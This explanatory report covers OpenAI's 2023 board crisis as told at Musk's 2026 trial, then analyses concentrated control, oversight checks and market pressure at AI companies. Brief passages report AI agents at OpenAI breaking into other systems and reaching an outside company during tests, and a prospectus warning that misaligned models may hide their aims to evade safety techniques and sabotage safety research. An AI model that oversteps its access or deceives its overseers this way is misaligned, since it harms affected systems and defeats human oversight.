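Over the weekend the directors negotiated over Altman's return while also looking for alternatives to him. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup". The board also discussed merging with Anthropic, which former OpenAI leaders had founded, and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI as well. Toner said she thought this was worth considering among a set of difficult options, according to Lopatto's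 (2026) live trial notes. A merger would have put two of the leading AI companies under one management.

By Sunday Murati, the interim chief executive, was working to bring Altman back. The two exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, one of which refers to her having already rehired him. The directors said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to stay on unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

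At about half past two on Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she answered. The directors had explained their reasons to her and would not change their minds. Altman replied that he was still willing to walk away if that would help.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America later recounted, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep the two men from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, and that he feared employees would leave en masse. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its supercomputers, so it could plausibly have continued the work with OpenAI's former staff. Murati also asked Nadella to state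 his support publicly, because it was important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Musk.

On the same Monday, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Without him, the directors who still opposed Altman were no longer a majority of the original board, and they had no obvious way to run the company if the staff left.

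The two sides settled on Tuesday, 21 November, when the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman, stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became the third director. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board, and Murati returned as chief technology officer.

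Neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained a board seat, and the new directors had to commission an independent review of the events. The journalist Ronan Farrow explained in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had made the review a condition of leaving. But Altman and Nadella, whose company was an investor the old board had kept out, both helped choose the new directors. The jury in 2026 saw texts in which the two men discussed who should join the board.

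In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. He counted people who had left and come back, including Pachocki, as retained. He also wrote that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me", which is hard to reconcile with the fear that the company would collapse unless he returned.

### The employees' letter

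Press reports during the crisis put the number of signers at about 700 of roughly 770 employees, and Field's later account puts it at more than 750. By either count, at least nine in ten employees had signed.

In the passages that Field quotes, the signers objected mainly to how the board had acted. They wrote that the process had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company", and complained that the directors had then replaced Murati against the company's interests. Murati was the first to sign. According to Toner, Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with directors had been a significant factor in the firing. Many of her colleagues therefore probably signed without knowing that she was a source of the complaints against Altman.

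Toner harshly criticized this in court. She said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner lost her own seat in the affair, so she has an interest in believing that one executive's silence defeated the board's decision. Still, if Murati had publicly explained her concerns while she was interim chief executive, staff would have found it harder to treat the firing as a whim of outsiders.

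Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The firing interrupted preparations for a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy shares from staff at a valuation of close to $90 billion. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* notes that the two events overlapped. If OpenAI collapsed, employees would lose the chance to sell, and a mass move to Microsoft would also have left them holding shares in a company that had lost much of its staff. Altman's return was the outcome most likely to save the sale. This evidence does not show how many of the signers were motivated by money.

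The trial revealed the motives of three signers, none of whom testified that they had signed out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, told the jury that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about AI safety. She said "it was my understanding at the time" that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* includes her full explanation. After the settlement, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced. She left in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved her team.

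Sutskever similarly testified that he had reversed himself because he thought the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. He had expressed regret in 2023 for his part in the firing, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he defended it in court. He said he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati testified the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

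Campbell, Murati and Sutskever are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of the more than 700 people who signed. Campbell appeared as a witness for Musk, and Murati and Sutskever had complained about Altman before the firing. Many of their colleagues no doubt did admire him, since hundreds joined an online campaign of hearts and slogans for his return. But the testimony shows that not every signature was a vote of confidence in Altman. Employees who distrusted him had just as much reason to sign if they feared the company would break up.

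Altman evidently knew about the letter in advance, so it was not purely a message from staff to the board. During the 78-message exchange, he asked Murati, who was then running the company, whether it was time to send it. She told him that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit and simply did not want his hand on AGI. The exchange doesn't prove that Altman organised the letter.

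### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review agreed to in the settlement. They hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary.

WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns" about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers also faulted the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key people, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the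 firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

Both sides could find support in the review. Taylor told reporters it had concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). WilmerHale also found that the original announcement, in which the board accused Altman of not being candid, accurately described the board's decision and reasons. It found that Altman's conduct did not *require* dismissal, but the conduct could still have justified it. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat and elected three more directors.

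The review deserves less weight than the volume of documents suggests. Taylor and Summers owed their positions to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should have gone would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. WilmerHale produced no written report, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Tech Brew summarised in 2026. Farrow, who worked on that investigation, said the lawyers gave their findings only in oral briefings. Outsiders therefore have only a summary of about 800 words, which they can't check against the evidence and which doesn't address whether Altman had misled anyone.

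### What the board had against Altman

Toner testified that Altman's firing had no single cause, and that the board had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. A report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes her concern that he was putting words into other people's mouths to get what he wanted. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She described "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behaviour, and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty.

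The former directors also complained that Altman had not told the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT to the public. McCauley said he had falsely told another director that she wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Directors worried that he was not disclosing potential conflicts of interest, including his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund.

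The complaint most closely related to AI safety concerned OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She testified that Altman had not told her the truth. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

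Accounts of this episode are muddled. McCauley identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and Business Insider's report of her testimony connects the false clearance with a launch in India. Campbell, however, said that in the Indian case Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. These are probably two incidents, because the model in Murati's story did get its review. The confusion also affected the questions from Musk's lawyers, who asked David Schizer, their paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model proved safe. If Murati is right that she sent it for review, his answer rests on a false premise, though he also said that a chief executive who gives the board incomplete information is a serious problem.

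Altman disputes the general charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. When Musk's lawyer suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Nadella offered another explanation for the firing, saying there may have been some "jealousies". He said he was speculating, since the directors had not given him specifics. Microsoft was also a defendant in the case.

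The four directors had almost certainly stopped trusting Altman. They gave that reason in writing the day they fired him, WilmerHale accepted it, and Toner and McCauley repeated it under oath. The best evidence that he deserved their distrust comes from Murati and Sutskever, who worked closely with him and complained before the firing. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati also told the court that by the autumn of 2023 he was "not always" candid with her, and that he undermined her and set executives against one another. But some of Sutskever's material came from Murati, so the two are not independent witnesses, and both have since founded companies that compete with OpenAI. Murati called her criticisms "completely management related".

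People also dispute whether the firing was about safety. Later evidence gives little support to a theory popular in 2023, that the directors thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. An internal memo that weekend denied that safety was the reason, and WilmerHale later denied it too. Toner testified that the safety of ChatGPT was not the main worry, and even Campbell said that the model released in India posed no great risk. Nobody has produced evidence that the board fired Altman to stop a particular model.

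Yet the directors believed he had been less than honest about safety procedure, among other things, and Sutskever's report explicitly made the link to safe AGI. McCauley testified that the board's main way of overseeing the for-profit company was being "called into question", because directors could not trust the information they received. A board in that position cannot tell whether a safety review has taken place. WilmerHale's finding is therefore accurate if a safety concern means fear of a dangerous product, but it is too narrow if the term also covers the board's ability to find out about one.

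The trial could not settle this. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety and told them that the case was not about whether AI damages humanity. Her rulings are part of the reason the trial record contains little safety evidence.

### The verdict of May 2026

In Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, the 2023 crisis served as evidence of how Altman and his allies ran the charity. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. If he had won, the defendants could have had to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also asked the court to dismantle the for-profit company and to remove Brockman and Altman, whom the board had tried and failed to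 remove in 2023.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and he had filed in 2024. He claimed he had recognised the breach only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the verdict indicated that jurors believed he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before filing. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. She said substantial evidence supported the finding and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

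Jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), although some headlines described OpenAI as cleared. The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should have barred his claim. The jury was never asked whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

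## The case that concentrated control creates single points of failure

In November 2023 four directors were enough to plunge one of the world's leading AI companies into crisis. Their decision concerned a chief executive, and it mostly affected people inside the company. Those who regard AI companies as single points of failure fear that an equally small group could make an equally bad decision about a dangerous model, and that everyone else would suffer for it. Different writers have defended different parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

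1. Only a few companies build frontier models.
2. In each company, very few people make the decisive choices.
3. The checks on those people are new, untested or easy to revoke.
4. Nobody can undo some of those choices.
5. One company's bad decision can therefore harm everyone.

### How few companies there are

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence written for governments, covers "market concentration and single points of failure". It puts the cost of developing a leading model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps out most newcomers and gives a few large companies a lot of power over how AI develops. The report separately warns that banks, hospitals and other critical services could fail together if they all relied on one faulty model. It found little research on predicting or preventing such failures.

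The OECD finds that technological leadership, judged by the quality and price of models, is highly contested, and that developers stay at the frontier for only a few months. This is a reason to doubt that any developer dominates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* likewise notes that membership of the leading group is changing fast.

Few companies can afford to develop leading AI models. American and Chinese developers make the vast majority of them, and according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI also found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

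Few companies develop advanced AI, even if the leader keeps changing. Rapid turnover helps customers, because a rival that catches up within months can replace a lost service. But it does not protect the public from a dangerous model, and the rival may soon be able to build one too.

### How few people decide

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is uneasy about the power that people like him hold. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports a February 2026 podcast interview in which he said there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading AI companies and that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei, after discussing authoritarian governments, wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". These companies have the data centres,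 the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to manipulate.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their own models internally, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. They begin using it to gather power for themselves. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom may refuse to take part, but capable AI systems could do much of their work.

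In ordinary corporate governance too, an executive who needs thousands of employees cannot ignore them, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 by threatening to leave. That restraint weakens as AI does more of the work. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

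Concentrated control can do harm even when the people in charge are not corrupt. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, which governance scholars wrote for INSEAD Knowledge soon after Altman's return, argues that no six people have the range of views, competence and experience to decide how fast AI should advance for the benefit of humanity. The scholars wanted industry bodies or governments to settle such questions. If they are right, appointing better directors would not be enough.

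Rosenbacke and colleagues, however, argue in *Who Can Say No?* that frontier AI has no single centre of control, because it depends on a chain of model developers, suppliers of computing power and organisations that use the models. Even inside one company, a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. They worry that people delegate these decisions one by one until nobody is in a position to refuse. On this account, a company can fail because responsibility is spread across too many people, even though only a few have the authority to call off a launch.

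One objection is that ordinary public companies also depend on a few people. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic's share structure borrows from the New York Times as well as from Meta, and few people would call the newspaper a systemic risk. Boards and shareholders also govern drug companies, defence contractors and nuclear operators, some of which could cause disasters.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who has helped design oversight of content moderation at Meta, offers two replies. The first is that courts, regulators and competitors can restrain a drug company, but an AI company with a decisive lead might outmanoeuvre all of them. This is speculative, since leads currently last only months. The second reply is stronger. Democratic societies do not let drug companies decide alone which medicines are safe to sell, or let nuclear operators set their own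 safety standards. Needing nobody else's approval sets AI companies apart more than having few people in charge does. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading AI company that had described who outside the company could stop any of its actions.

### Founder control as a shield and as a hazard

Concentrated control can also protect safety. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of its model Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

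Anthropic made another costly choice when it refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive away customers, however the case ends.

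Investors who could replace management might have demanded a compromise in either case. Anthropic makes a similar argument for founder control in its prospectus, calling its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a passage KSL quotes.

These examples show that founders can accept a loss on principle, but not that they need a permanent majority of votes to do so. Both decisions came before Anthropic issued the share that gives its founders 50.1% of the general vote, and company law gives an ordinary board wide freedom to turn down profitable business. The story of the delayed release also rests on Amodei's own account.

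The same votes would protect a founder who wanted to rush. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made this point to Elon Musk in 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing over its structure. In an email quoted in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, they urged him to avoid any arrangement under which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". They objected to the power itself, whatever Musk intended to do with it. The essay compares today's AI leaders to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture. Only his own will constrained him, and his successors were free to abandon his values.

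Founder control also protects a company from its investors but not from its competitors. Anthropic's founders, for example, can safely ignore a shareholder revolt but still fear falling behind. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. But each company controls only its own pace. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down alone.

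A company could reduce the risk of concentrated control by denying founders the power to release a model over a safety committee's objections. Founders would keep the power they need to refuse investors who want an early release. OpenAI has separated these powers on paper by letting the Foundation's committee halt a release, but Meta and SpaceX have not separated them.

### What counts as a check

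Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard for institutional control requires someone who can detect a problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what was done, and who stands to lose something by failing to act. They distinguish this from technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor and stop the AI system. An off switch is of little use unless someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it.

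None of the leading companies clearly meets this standard. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee may not learn of a problem in time. Anthropic's trustees act mainly by replacing directors, which is slow, and nobody at Meta can overrule Zuckerberg.

The paper also holds that a power to stop which nobody has ever used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". An unused veto may still work as a deterrent, since executives who expect a refusal may never propose a reckless launch, but outsiders cannot distinguish such a veto from one that would fail under pressure. Companies can meet the standard without waiting for an emergency by testing their procedure under independent observation. If a company has neither used nor tested its power to stop, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather it admitted this than described a process.

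They also do not want companies to compete over the number of stops, because frequent stops can mean that supervisors are vigilant or that earlier work was careless. A more useful number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

An example from banking supports this distrust of unused powers. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse, used much of it and expressed concerns for years. But it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. In OpenAI's crisis that same year, the directors did use their power to fire Sam Altman, but their decision lasted less than a week, which suggests that a check must also withstand the reaction to its use.

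Companies can also weaken checks they adopted voluntarily. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, reports growing concern among safety researchers about companies quietly raising the level of risk at which safeguards apply, releasing models without published safety evaluations, and switching off safeguards between model generations. The paper attributes these practices to competition rather than to the ethics of individual companies. If that is correct, replacing one company's leaders would do little to stop them, and several companies could weaken their safeguards at once.

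*The Enlightened Absolutists* makes a similar complaint about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution, and can rewrite it at any time. But the essay goes too far in concluding that nobody could check Anthropic if it abandoned its principles. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the company's directors, and dismantling the trust is much harder than revising a company policy.

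Still, no outside body appoints the trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that entrusting such decisions to five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust moves some power away from Anthropic's executives, but only to another very small group.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Any check on an irreversible decision has to come beforehand. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a clear example, because the company cannot take them back once other people have copied them.

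A company that keeps its weights private can more easily withdraw a model, because customers reach it through the company's own service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order shows that access to a released model can be revoked, and that users can lose it suddenly for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

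Withdrawing a model cannot undo harm it has already caused, however, and some of that harm could occur before release. Anthropic warned in its prospectus about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Used inside the company, such a model could undermine safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of its successors. Anthropic added that newer models are better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims, so the company may become less able to measure the problem. Entrusting safety research to a flawed model could therefore do lasting damage before anyone had reason to challenge the decision.

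The OpenAI Foundation's committee can block releases, but that power cannot prevent failures that happen before release. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during internal training and tests, and reached an outside company without being released. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, but to prevent the break-ins that way, it would have had to know that the existing procedures were inadequate.

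The claim of irreversibility is weaker for economic and political power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to reverse, because advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves and eliminate competition. The OECD's finding that companies lead for only a few months suggests that these advantages have not yet eliminated competition.

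*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a fair test for claims that concentrated control will lead to catastrophe. Concentration alone does not establish this, so anyone predicting catastrophe needs to explain how a company's influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is easy to explain for copied weights, because correction comes too late. It is harder to explain for a gradual build-up of market power, which governments and rivals have time to resist. The paper adds that spreading powerful AI more widely is not automatically safe either.

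### From one company to everyone

Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely such an incident is. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but his estimate covers all causes, not just failures of corporate governance.

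*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, gives a figure of 40% for catastrophic harm from governance failure under business as usual, though that category is much broader than the governance of companies. One anonymous expert commented that a developer could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the economy but would face no liability if the same AI caused human extinction. The expert added that reckless development at any one company threatens the employees of all the others. Good governance at one company therefore does not protect it from its rivals' mistakes.

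A simple calculation shows why the number of companies matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five companies has a 5% chance per year of a serious governance failure, and that the failures are independent. The chance that at least one company fails in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Over three years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

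The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of companies. The last column adds a 2% chance per year of a common shock that makes every company fail at once.

| Companies | At least one fails in a year | All fail in the same year | All fail in the same year, with the common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 23% | About 3 in 10 million | 2% |
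| 10 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion | 2% |

Having more companies therefore reduces the risk of losing a service, but raises the risk of catastrophe if a failure at any one of them is enough to cause it. In that case, each of the five companies is a single point of failure, because the other four cannot prevent the harm by being careful.

The common shock removes most of the protection that comes from having several companies. With five companies, it raises the chance of losing all of them from about 3 in 10 million to 2%, and doubling the number of companies barely lowers that chance. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) counts such correlated risk across the industry as a systemic failure. The risk could come from shared suppliers, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.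 It could also come from competitive pressure to weaken safeguards.

A common shock has less effect on the chance that at least one company fails. If the shock adds to each company's 5% risk, that chance rises only from 23% to 24%. If the shock is already part of the 5%, the chance falls to about 16%, because more of the failures happen together. Assuming that companies fail independently therefore badly understates the chance that all of them fail, but it can overstate the chance that at least one does.

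The 5% figure has little evidence behind it. Five companies over the four years since ChatGPT's release make roughly twenty company-years, and the clearest breakdown was OpenAI's in 2023. One failure in twenty company-years gives a rate of 5% a year, but with so few observations the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 20%.

Most governance failures would not cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's crisis caused no known harm to the public. If one serious failure in a hundred led to catastrophe, the five companies in the example would together create a risk of about 0.25% a year, or 2.5% over a decade. If only one in ten thousand did, the risk would be a hundred times smaller. Nobody can estimate that fraction from experience, because no governance failure at an AI company has yet caused a catastrophe.

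## The case that markets and employees correct governance crises

There is a reasonable case that governance failures at AI companies end before they can harm the public. These companies need scarce staff, outside investment, paying customers and, increasingly, the confidence of the stock market. Leaders who run a company badly start to lose all of these, and must change course or leave. On this view, the quick end of OpenAI's 2023 crisis was a sign that these pressures work.

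Few people defend the strong form of this argument, that pressure from markets and employees makes other checks unnecessary. Most writers who remarked on the power of OpenAI's employees were drawing lessons for boards and said little about public safety. Stating the argument at full strength requires combining their observations with two older theories of how badly run organisations recover.

### Manne on takeovers, Hirschman on exit and voice

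In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that shareholders no longer controlled large American companies. FEE, a free-market foundation, says this is because the average shareholder owns too little of any company to bother monitoring its managers or trying to replace them.

The law professor Henry Manne, in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965), replied that control of a company is a valuable asset in its own right, and that outsiders compete to buy it. Suppose bad management has pushed a company's shares down to $70, when competent managers could make them worth $100. A bidder can buy the shares at $85, replace the managers and gain $15 a share. The shareholders need not organise or understand what went wrong, as long as they accept a good price. Carney (1999), in *The Legacy of "The Market for Corporate Control"*, reads Manne as showing that managers face potential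 competition for their jobs, so the mechanism may work without an actual bid. The theory depends on Manne's stated premise that share prices closely track how efficiently managers run their companies.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when they dislike what an organisation is doing. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit hurts the organisation, but departures alone don't show its leaders what is wrong. Leaders can learn that from complaints, but they can ignore complaints unless the people making them might leave. Hirschman also observed that easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first.

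### Where the pressure comes from

OpenAI's employees combined exit and voice when they threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, makes the strongest case that AI staff have unusual power. A technologist once told the essay's author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but still only a few people can extend what models do, and standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, as Startup Daily noted during the crisis, so researchers there can join a rival almost immediately.

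A decision that threatens employees' work, pay or principles can set off a revolt within days. Employees need to know only what the leaders have decided and whether enough colleagues will leave with them, since one person who leaves alone loses a job and changes little. A joint letter shows them how many others are prepared to leave. Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's employees also made their threat to leave much less risky to carry out.

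Ram Charan wrote in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent* that he could not recall employees ever before claiming power over the board of a multibillion-dollar organisation and winning. RealClearMarkets' *The OpenAI Power Struggle Has Implications Beyond OpenAI* (2023) described Altman's support among staff as a power centre that could overwhelm the board's formal authority. In a Bloomberg Law article that Rutgers reposted, the law professor Yaron Nili called the employee revolt a watershed for labour. Rebecca Givan, who studies labour relations, found it unusual for workers to organise in support of their boss. She compared it to the case of Market Basket, a supermarket chain whose ousted president got his job back after employees and customers protested for several weeks in 2014. None of these writers claimed that employees would protect the public, as the Brookings article did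 when it called AI staff "society's first line of defense and its last".

Investors act more slowly than employees, because their pressure builds over months as a company's money runs down. Young companies raise money in stages, and investors can refuse the next round or attach conditions to it. A company that spends much more than it earns has to take those conditions seriously. Investors need to see accounts and plans, which private companies show to their large backers but rarely to the public. Ann Lipton, a law professor, predicted in the Bloomberg Law article that nobody would again invest in a company built like OpenAI without more power to oversee it. Part of OpenAI's funding in 2025 was conditional on its becoming a for-profit company, according to BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025). Investors got much of what they wanted, though the Foundation kept control of the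 board. Slides by Gadinis (2026) for a class on corporate AI law describe OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board as keeping formal control "until investors overwhelm it".

This leverage weakens once a company has plenty of cash. For example, the money from Anthropic's share sales would cover its contractual commitments for about 20 months at the current rate, even without revenue.

Customers can leave when a service becomes expensive, unreliable or embarrassing to use, and they can notice these problems without inside information. Those whose software works with several companies' models might switch in a day, while a large firm with a long contract could need many months. Customers probably matter less in a short crisis. By Altman's account, OpenAI lost no customers in November 2023, so lost sales did not make the board give way.

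If a company cannot be saved, rivals can hire its people and serve its customers, so the public loses little. Microsoft was ready to do this within three days of Altman's dismissal, although its licence to OpenAI's technology gave it a head start that most competitors would lack. Schneier on Security describes a common substitute, the "reverse-acquihire", in which a technology company hires a start-up's best people without buying the start-up. To do this, a rival mainly needs to know who those people are, and it usually does because the field is so small.

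A stock-market listing adds legal duties to disclose information to investors and a share price that can react within minutes to anything traders learn. When the price falls, employees' stock loses value, raising capital becomes more expensive and, if Manne was right, takeover bidders take an interest. Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are listed, leaving OpenAI as the only private company of the six. Disclosure has already had one useful effect, the publication of Anthropic's trust agreement.

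### Employees who are also investors

Employees push a company in the direction they want, and many own part of it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees and suppliers with a large stake in a company's future profits "superstakeholders". OpenAI and Anthropic took power from shareholders because shareholders want profit, but they left their boards exposed to employees and suppliers who also want profit and are harder to replace than shareholders. OpenAI's staff, for example, had a share sale to protect when they revolted.

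The Brookings piece replies that staff have less reason than executives to maximise the stock's value above all else, take less pride in past decisions and see the technology's flaws more clearly. One could add that employees who are already rich can afford to resign on principle, and that those who own stock have a strong reason to stop a decision that might destroy the company.

These replies describe individuals fairly, and the testimony about the 2023 letter confirms that people signed it from mixed motives. But a mass threat to quit needs a cause that nearly everyone shares, such as saving the company from collapse. Delaying a profitable model to remove a small risk of disaster probably isn't such a cause, even if a third of the staff would support it. The Brookings author concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that others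 with similar ideas will replace people who resign. This is close to Hirschman's worry about exit, because the company loses the voices it most needs if the most cautious researchers leave first.

The Brookings essay appeared around January 2025, and employees' leverage may have shrunk since then as AI has taken over more of their work. A defender could answer that the remaining experts are worth more than ever, as Meta's offer suggests, and that a smaller group can organise more easily, but such a group would also be easier to buy off.

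A successful revolt can weaken boards even when the employees are right. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson argue that boards should have the courage to reverse mistaken decisions, but that a board almost always loses credibility when it does so mainly because of outside pressure. They compare the revolt to informal unionisation and think it could embolden workers elsewhere to defy unpopular boards. A board with good reason to dismiss a popular chief executive may therefore hesitate. The law professor Jill Fisch was less troubled by the turmoil. She told Bloomberg Law that almost any abrupt change of leadership brings upheaval, and that this shouldn't stop boards from making big changes they think necessary.

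### Companies that nobody can take over

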